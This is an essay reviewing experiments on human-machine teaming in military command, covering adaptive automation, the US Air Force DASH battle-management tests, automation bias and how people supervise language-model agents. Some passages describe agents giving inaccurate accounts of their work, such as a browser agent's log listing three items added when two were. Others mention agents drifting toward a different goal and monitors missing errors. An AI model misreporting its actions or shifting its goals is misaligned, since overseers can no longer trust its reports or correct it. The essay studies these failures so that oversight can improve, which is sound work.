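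The same reasoning applies to fan-out, the number of agents one operator can supervise. An enemy who knows that one operator supervises five drones can attack them all at once. If each drone needs 45 seconds of attention and the operator handles them one at a time, the operator won't reach the last one for three minutes.

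## Experiments that vary the division of control

To test whether an overloaded operator does better after handing work to a machine, researchers give comparable people the same mission, vary how tasks are split between person and machine, and measure the results. Most of these experiments have used simulators and civilian volunteers, and the software in the older ones did one narrow job. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of similar tests using newly written AI tools and serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in an air battle.

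### Help for an operator who falls behind

An adaptive division, in which the system changes who holds control, ought to work best if the system steps in only when a person needs help. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested this on 16 adults aged 18 to 28. Each supervised a simulated aircraft and a ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets the aircraft detected, restarted or rerouted the ground vehicle when it stopped, and answered radio calls. As a measure of their awareness, they also had to press a key whenever a unit's icon moved on the map, which happened eight times per mission.

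In a preliminary experiment without automation, participants noticed 35% of the moves that occurred while they were working on the aircraft's targets, and only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing status bar.

The main experiment compared three arrangements. In the manual condition, participants identified every target themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through each mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four icon moves. The table shows participants' awareness after the halfway point and their ratings of their workload over the whole mission.

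| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly beat manual work. The adaptive kind also beat the static kind on icon moves and workload, though not significantly on the questions. (The paper gives the relative gain in icon moves noticed as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Its own figures give 35%.)

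Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the adaptive system's sensitivity to differences between people and from moment to moment. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions the 16 participants completed. In those 60, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. The results were also the same when the researchers excluded the participants who had managed without help. Something other than well-targeted help must therefore explain most of the 15-point difference, and the researchers don't identify it.

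A 2013 experiment with several simulated aircraft tested whether people might benefit simply because the level of autonomy changes occasionally. The level changed with the operator's performance in one group and with elapsed time in the other. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, although the level changed more often in the performance-based group. This doesn't rule out a small benefit from monitoring the operator, but it makes the 2009 result weaker evidence of one.

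Four icon moves are also weak evidence for deciding to take over part of somebody's job. A person who notices half of all moves on average will, by chance, notice fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time. Measuring over a longer period would misclassify fewer people but delay the help. The software never misidentified targets in the experiment, so the experiment measured the benefit of handing work to software that does it correctly.

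### How much of a decision to hand over

An agent can take a larger or smaller part in a single decision. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, asked people to supervise four simulated drones searching for soldiers along possible convoy routes. Participants had to make sure each soldier was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose the route free of enemies. Each participant flew four five-minute missions, one under each arrangement in the table. In every mission, the drones found all but two of the soldiers. When they also did the labelling, they got two labels wrong.

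| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's part in labelling | None | Suggests a label | Preselects a label | Selects and confirms a label |
| The participant's part | Selects and confirms | Selects and confirms | Confirms or changes | May review and change |
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
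| Wrong route chosen (41 people) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly higher, and stress and workload significantly lower, in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. There were no significant differences within either pair. Rebensky and colleagues favour consent because it eased the burden on participants while keeping them involved. Participants left the largest share of the agents' labelling errors uncorrected under veto. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

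These results are the reverse of what a designer would expect from the level of autonomy alone. Under both advice and consent, the agent proposes a label and the participant decides. The main difference is that under consent the menu is already set to the agent's choice. The wording also changes from saying that the drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy to saying that it has "marked" one. These small changes to the screen raised accuracy by four percentage points. The agent gains a right to decide only in the step from consent to veto, and that step made almost no difference to accuracy.

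Participants added little to the agents' accuracy. Rebensky and colleagues give the number of targets per mission as 24 in one place and 26 in another. If there were 26, a participant who did nothing in the veto condition would have left the agents' four errors in place and finished with 22 targets right, or 84.6%. Participants in that condition reached 88.5%, about one more target. Participants who labelled every target themselves did no better than the agents would have done unsupervised.

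The route choices are the part of this experiment most like a commander's decision, but only seven of the 164 were mistakes, which is too few to rank the arrangements. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took by hand to check the drones, were far from average. Excluding outliers is common, but a command team would most want to know about people with extreme trust or distrust.

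*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar comparison involving weapons. In one condition, a computer found and identified targets and the pilot controlled weapon release. In the other, automation handled all of the targeting. Pilots responded faster in a separate monitoring task when they controlled weapon release. The researchers conclude, on grounds of performance alone, that pilots should keep that control. This is a weaker basis for a rule than the moral argument made by van Diggelen and colleagues, since a better automated system could reverse the result.

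### Giving orders or dividing up roles

In both of these experiments, a person supervised machines. A team can also give the agent its own role, so that it does its share of the mission without waiting for instructions. In a 2019 experiment, 24 participants each worked with a teammate to defend a simulated base using several uncrewed vehicles. In the operator-driven structure, the participant directed the teammate as a supervisor. In the role-driven structure, the two divided the mission into roles. The teammate was a person for some participants and an autonomous agent for the rest. Everyone completed four 30-minute trials, covering both structures at two levels of difficulty.

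The role-driven teams did better on every measure of performance and reported less workload. Performance did not detectably differ between teams with a human teammate and teams with an agent, although pairs of people communicated more and participants rated a human teammate as more trustworthy and reliable. The 24 participants were split between these two kinds of team, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The evidence for the advantage of roles is stronger because every participant tried both structures.

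The result is consistent with fan-out calculations, since a supervisor has to spend time on each instruction and an agent acting as a colleague with its own role needs fewer of them. But Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015), who studied several operators working with a mixed group of autonomous vehicles, think that teams in fast-changing conditions have to balance agents' independence against the risk that the agents will act in conflicting ways. Fixed roles may also work badly when something unexpected happens, because one team member can be overloaded while another has little to do.

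Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, tested tools for reassigning tasks during a mission. Twenty-eight US soldiers, in two teams of 14, each took part in ten simulated combat missions over five days. A squad of seven, made up of three drivers, three gunners and a commander, ran one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones. In half the missions, software alerted the soldiers when it might help to switch tasks or call a set manoeuvre, and a second tool let them reassign tasks. For example, a soldier could stop driving a robotic vehicle and start keeping watch for another. Because the system proposed changes and the soldiers made them, this division of control lies between adaptive and adaptable.

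Mullins and Fiore measured performance by how quickly the team finished the mission, and combined it with each soldier's reported workload:

efficiency = *z*(performance) − *z*(workload),

where *z* expresses a score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A positive value means that the team did better than its members' effort would suggest. Efficiency was about half a standard deviation higher with the tools. Soldiers also used more words associated with reasoning, such as "think", and a more positive tone.

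Drivers and gunners gained about equally. Commanders gained much less, as Mullins and Fiore had expected for roles with fewer chances to multitask or pass work on. This is their most important result for command teams because it suggests that tools for shifting work may do little for the person who sets the team's goals.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Both teams improved, but one team's efficiency rose from −0.70 to 0.00 and the other's only from −0.27 to −0.07. The members of the first team knew each other less well, and the software may have made up for that, but other differences between the teams could also explain the gap. The 280 individual scores are also based on only 20 mission times, because all members of a team share the same time. Speed is an incomplete measure of success in combat, since a team can finish sooner by taking more risks.

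### Better routine work and worse recovery

Single experiments of this size often disagree, which is a reason to combine them. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the best-known attempt, a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine took over a later stage of the work (for example, choosing an action as well as analysing information) or did more within a stage. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A correlation of 1 means every step up in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means every step up went with a lower one.

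More automation was associated with better routine performance while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51), but with worse performance after it broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29). Reported workload fell somewhat too (−0.24), though the evidence for this was weaker.

The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. On the frigate, this would be the change from software that merges radar data into a picture to software that picks the procedure for each track. One plausible reason is that officers no longer have to keep thinking about the situation when the software chooses for them.

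A designer can weigh the two effects by multiplying the loss from a failure by its probability. Suppose a more automated console saves ten minutes on each watch, but recovering from a failure takes two hours longer. The extra automation is worthwhile if failures occur less than once in 12 watches. This calculation works for faults that arise at random, but an enemy who can jam the console will do so when those two hours matter most.

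Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems behave in ways nobody can deduce from results on simple ones, and would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. The 18 experiments give them some support, since results varied widely and in several of them people recovered equally well whatever the degree of automation. The experiments date from 1990 to about 2013, so none involved an agent that could explain its recommendation or answer a question about it. It is not yet known whether such explanations would keep an officer aware enough to recover from a failure. However, most of the proposed remedies leave people depending on the machine, and that dependence causes the loss of awareness.

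### Battle managers with and without AI tools

The US Air Force's 2025 tests in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), come closer to complex work. In each test, several software teams, mostly from private companies, had a week or two to build tools for one kind of decision. The Air Force compared results with and without the tools.

DASH 1, in April 2025, tested software tools for deciding how to respond to something that turns up in a battle. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, from attack to rescue or resupply. The frigate officer faced a similar question about the unknown aircraft. US and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools, then similar ones with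 them. Average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

Because the run with tools always came second, the battle managers had already practised. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it may account for part of the gain. Having half the participants start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools. It would also have shown how well people manage after a tool is taken away.

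DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, gave the tools the narrower task of matching a weapon system to an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human teams, with similar accuracy. In one case, 70% of recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that share above 90%.

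Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the experiments, was more guarded. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he recalled that the machine produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But he said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. He partly blamed the short development time, and expected that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

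The two accounts are compatible on accuracy, because plans can be as good as people's on average and still include bad ones. They are harder to reconcile on quantity, since ten plans is only about three times as many as three, not 30 times. The figures may come from different tools or count different things. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Past a certain point, more options add to the work of whoever has to choose. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 300 options would need 50 minutes to review them, and if 30% were invalid, about 90 would be useless.

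The article's headline calls the errors hallucinations, but Claude's example is an omission. The infrared weapon was real, but the tool had failed to take the weather into account. A hallucinating model makes something up, such as a weapon that doesn't exist, and an officer can catch that by checking a list. To catch an omission, the officer has to think of the missing factor.

### The best tool against tired planners

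DASH 3 produced the most quoted result. In September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked with seven software teams to produce courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

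Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, qualified the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship. They gave people one hour and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intent and tables of weapons data. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered some of this material when rushed.

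The winning tool also relied on preparation by its developers, who had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts into a form the software could use. The 97% therefore reflects this preparation as well as the software, whereas the people who achieved 48% had to absorb the same information themselves.

Choosing the best of several tools after seeing their scores also inflates the result. If all seven tools were equally good, with 85% of their plans valid in the long run, and the Air Force judged 30 plans from each, the best would score about 93% on average by luck alone. The published accounts give neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans, so readers can't calculate how much of the lead is luck. A lead of 49 percentage points over the human planners is too large for luck to explain unless the number of plans was tiny.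 But the lead is much weaker evidence of how a randomly chosen tool would perform, or how the same tool would perform if tested again.

A plan judged "valid" may still need a good deal of work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave operators a starting point.

Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. But the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This makes the result a poor test of whether developers had fixed the problem Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

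### Who chooses among the plans

DASH mainly varies who writes the plans. A commander dividing control also needs to know who should choose among them, who may change the chosen plan during execution, and what should trigger a transfer of that authority. The published results barely address these questions. In DASH 2, the Air Force compared people working alone with people using the tools, and its researchers collected data on workload and teamwork. The U.S. Department of War reports only the researchers' general finding that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre of the process.

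Officers whose own plans are valid 48% of the time might still recognise a bad plan, because choosing a plan and writing one are separate skills. Or they might lack the knowledge of electronic warfare that both tasks require. Their skill at choosing matters when the tool is right 97% of the time, because reviewing such accurate output can easily do more harm than good. DASH 3 could have measured that skill by recording which plan each officer picked and scoring those choices alongside the machine's.

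People can also refuse to use the machine at all. Several years earlier, DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested AI assistants in the cockpits of fighter jets. The War Zone reports that at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. If an experiment scored only the machine's output, that refusal would not lower the assistant's score.

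Short scenarios also don't show how a division of control works when the goal changes, as the wind forced it to in the forest fire. Each DASH problem began with a stated intent and finished within about an hour, and none of the published accounts describes that intent changing partway through. To test the effect of such a change, the organisers would have to alter the intent halfway through a scenario and see who noticed that the current plan no longer served it.

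### Where simulators and exercises agree and clash

Both kinds of evidence show that machines speed up routine work. In the simulators, they also reduced the effort people reported. These findings hold across software from different decades, and for students as well as soldiers.

The experiments differ sharply on how much machines improve the quality of the work. Giving the agent a larger part raised accuracy by about five percentage points in Rebensky's experiment, while the best tool in DASH 3 beat people by 49. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this gap. Rebensky's task, labelling soldiers in photographs, is well within a person's abilities, and the researchers had fixed the agents' reliability at about 92%. DASH 3 involved absorbing 20 pages of unfamiliar data and planning across several domains in an hour, which is beyond most people. If the tasks do explain the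 gap, the benefit of handing over a decision depends on how far the problem exceeds what a person can take in, as Simon's account of bounded rationality would suggest.

In DASH 3, the best machine handled problems that were unfamiliar to the operators better than they did, which seems to contradict the common advice that people should take control when a situation is unfamiliar. However, the briefing contained everything needed to solve those problems, and the developers had organized that information beforehand. Software is well suited to this kind of unfamiliar problem. DASH 3 provides little evidence about whether people or machines would first notice a threat that no briefing would have listed, such as a trawler that starts laying mines.

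The largest gap is that the published DASH results include no test of how operators cope when a tool fails. DASH tools recommend what to do about a contact, which weapon to use and what plan to follow, which puts them all past the point where the 2014 meta-analysis found that recovery from failure tends to suffer. Simulator studies measured that harm by switching the automation off and making people carry on by hand. A similar test would be easy to add to DASH. After several hours with a tool that writes a plan in under a minute, operators would lose it without warning and have to produce the next plan themselves. Their results could then be compared with the 19 minutes and 48% accuracy of people who had never had the tool.

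## Experiments on how well people supervise and correct an agent

Taking a tool away without warning would show whether operators can still do the work by hand. In a real operation, though, an agent may fail unannounced and keep producing plans, some of them bad. The supervisor then has to notice the problem, diagnose it and correct it. Researchers have tested people on these steps, first with the simple automation of the 1990s and recently with agents built on language models.

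### Dropping out of the loop

A person flying an aircraft by hand repeatedly watches what it does and corrects it. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and a person who leaves the correcting to a machine is out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, apply the term to anyone who supervises a computer, monitors it or only accepts or rejects its actions. They say such people miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of the situation and forget how to do the work themselves.

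The harm can stay hidden while the automation works. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not notice the failure. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively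 receiving it. If so, supervisors need to keep doing some of the thinking, because telling them to pay more attention won't help much.

Operators need time to rebuild awareness even in simple tasks, as they did in Crandall and colleagues' experiment when software chose their next robot. Staff in a command post have far more to catch up on, and the frigate officer with twenty seconds left has no time to do it.

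Kaber and Endsley tested which parts of a job a person should keep. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, at ten levels of automation ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening in the task. Students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped only to carry out actions they had chosen. They eliminated fewer when it also helped devise the strategy, although more boxes reached the centre under fully manual control than at any other level.

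This suggests leaving planning to people and execution to machines, nearly the opposite of DASH, where the software wrote the plans. The difference may come from how hard the planning was. A student can work out a strategy for moving boxes in a moment, but a staff can't absorb 20 pages of weapons data that quickly. The automation of the 1990s also couldn't answer a supervisor's questions. An officer who can ask an agent why it moved a drone might get back into the loop faster, but neither of these experiments could test that.

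### Watching for rare errors

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events during a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small, regular jumps but occasionally made a double jump, and to report the double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

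A reliable agent makes this kind of watch harder because its errors are rarer. If an agent produces ten outputs an hour and 97% of them are right, its supervisor will meet about one error in a four-hour watch, and checking the dozens of other outputs will find nothing wrong. Kaber and Endsley call the result complacency and say it usually arises with highly reliable automation. Their trials were too short to measure a decline in vigilance, as are most recent experiments with AI.

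Complacency can lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off from Detroit with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set. They had not checked the settings themselves, and the automatic warning they relied on had failed. The crash killed all but one of the people on board. An operator could make the same kind of error when an agent tracks minelaying trawlers without reporting a threat.

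### Taking the machine's advice

Automation bias also produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. These are easier to study because an experimenter can give wrong advice and count how many people take it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how advice affected the decisions of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

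Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on what they knew about it, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

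The curve shows who changed their mind, whether the advice was right or wrong, which is not quite the same as showing who is biased. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance, and most participants did little better themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice. Few people were near the top of the scale, and they might have differed from the rest in other ways, so an army can't assume that giving its officers more experience with AI would move them along the curve.

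### Cadets, officers and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those where the AI was right, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

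This is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but weaker evidence for Kahn and colleagues' preferred explanation, military and AI training. In their statistical model, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers from one country who answered three years after the civilians.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), while civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description did not predict whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised that.

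They also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, and conclude that training had not removed distrust of algorithms. The trial counts cast doubt on this. Kahn and colleagues say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would produce about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer was counted as rejecting correct advice.

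There is less evidence about serving officers, and much of it concerns attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Such answers may not predict behaviour. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, even though they scored slightly higher on a general scale of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59).

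Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations are wrong. That is several times the rate among the civilians in the aircraft task. Some of the difference may be because the aircraft task made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer at a console may see the agent's label first.

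Trust can also depend on traits unrelated to accuracy. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people guided aircraft past enemy fire with the help of six artificial teammates. All six had the same error rates, 10% false positives and 10% false negatives, and differed only in the rank shown by the stars on their uniforms and in whether they had a human face and voice. Participants accepted more recommendations from the human-like teammates and from those of lower rank. Gall and Stanton had expected people to defer to a human-like superior, as soldiers defer to their superiors. The participants were civilians recruited through Facebook, so soldiers might still defer to a human-like agent of higher rank.

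### Showing the agent's reasoning

The obvious remedy is to let supervisors see how the agent reached its answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with a current language-model agent that operates a web browser, in three studies of 12 people each. Most or all of the participants worked for a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could read a log of the agent's steps. Many found the logs long, repetitive and cumbersome to review when they returned to a task. Participants and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In one case, the log listed three items as added to an order when the agent had added only two, and the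 participant believed the log.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the log. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. They found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

For the third study, the researchers built the list into a new display that linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the rest.

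| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of judgement imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new display, they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers, which accounts for the whole gain, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

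The rise in misplaced confidence is more troubling, though its size is also uncertain with so few participants. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had logged as met, even when the log was wrong. A similar display in a command post might show a tick beside "route avoids enemy air defences" because the agent had checked the route against its own outdated map. An officer would need a source of information other than the agent to catch that error.

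Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. An officer usually can't redo the task. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, proposes for testing that a pilot under combat time pressure may be better served by a recommendation, its rationale, the system's confidence and its next action than by an exhaustive explanation. The largest collection of experiments on people working with AI suggests that displaying confidence doesn't guarantee better decisions.

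### When the combination does worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. A negative value means the combination did worse.

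| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
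| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision, much as a commander approves an agent's plan. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

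How well people and an AI did together depended most on which was better alone. In one set of experiments, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In a command team, a human check is therefore likely to help least where the agent most outperforms the officer.

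The comparison is harsh because researchers knew which side was better only after measuring both, while a commander has to choose before the operation. Where law or policy requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone may be more relevant, and the combination did well in that comparison. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform.

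The better results for creative work are encouraging for planning, since writing a course of action is more like composing a document than sorting photographs. But only 34 of the 370 results concerned creation, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Choosing among finished plans is a decision task, and human-AI combinations tended to do worse on those. All the experiments predate today's language-model agents.

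### Making supervision work

Most of these experiments gave people little preparation for working with the machine, so they may underestimate what a trained supervisor can do. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. Midwood recommends that pilots practise with false alarms, missed detections, lost communications and conflicting recommendations. A staff could go further and plant known errors in the agent's output during exercises, which would make errors less rare and allow the staff to measure how many each reviewer catches.

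Another safeguard is to have people make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer, so that they can't copy it. This also lets a team benefit from differences between human and machine errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

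To see why this helps, suppose an officer and an agent each label 80% of contacts correctly as friendly or hostile, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on a wrong label only 4% of the time and disagree 32% of the time, so a second officer can concentrate on the disagreements. The drawback is that the first officer still has to judge every contact, which is the work the agent was supposed to take over. Independent judgement therefore suits a few important decisions better than a stream of routine ones.

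Supervisors can also save their attention for the errors that need it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) analyses 1,403 errors by language-model agents that were browsing the web and editing documents. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, and in 553 of those cases they first showed visibly that they had recognised the error. Interrupting at every error would therefore have been unnecessary about half the time, but the other 678 errors would have remained without intervention.

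A simple way to choose review points is to require a check before any action the team cannot undo. The browser agent in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues already asks for approval before irreversible actions. In a command post, the team can give an agent that sends a drone to the wrong search area some time to correct itself, but a person should check before the agent releases a weapon. This saves attention but does not make the check more accurate. An officer who approves only weapon releases may also know little about the events that led to each one, which is the out-of-the-loop problem again.

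The best argument for keeping people as supervisors is that they may recognise a situation that the agent's model doesn't include. The meta-analysis offers some indirect support, because combining people and AI helped most where people working alone outperformed AI working alone. However, its experiments used tasks that both could already do, and none presented anything like fishing boats that start laying mines. It is reasonable to expect people to have an advantage in such cases, but these experiments did not test it.

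### Trained staffs under fire

The aircraft survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, and Gall and Stanton's trials lasted at most 40 seconds each. Nobody was tired or frightened, and a wrong answer harmed no one. Fear and exhaustion might make officers rely more on an agent, or make them stick to their first impression and ignore the agent, but these experiments don't indicate which is more likely.

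The experiments also tested people one at a time. In a staff, an intelligence officer may challenge a label the operations officer has accepted, or everyone may assume somebody else has checked it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation rather than from any individual's bias. They suggest testing this with whole teams, and repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

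Trust changes over months of working with the same agent, as people learn where it fails or stop checking its work. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies of people working with AI, including military ones, and calls for research that follows teams over time in real settings.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's main worry is that officers who rely on AI throughout their careers may never develop the judgement to command, which they argue comes from repeatedly deciding for oneself in uncertain conditions. Testing this would take even longer, because researchers would have to follow two groups of officers for years, one with AI and one without. West Point already trains all its cadets to work with AI, so it could not supply the second group.

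## Tests of how reliable the agents are

How closely officers must watch an agent depends partly on how it fails. An agent that makes rare but recognisable mistakes is fairly easy to supervise, but it is much harder to supervise one that answers the same question differently each time or gradually adopts a different goal. These failures are among the limits on an agent's rationality, and researchers have begun to measure them separately from its skill.

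*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws four aspects of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

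### What testers take for granted

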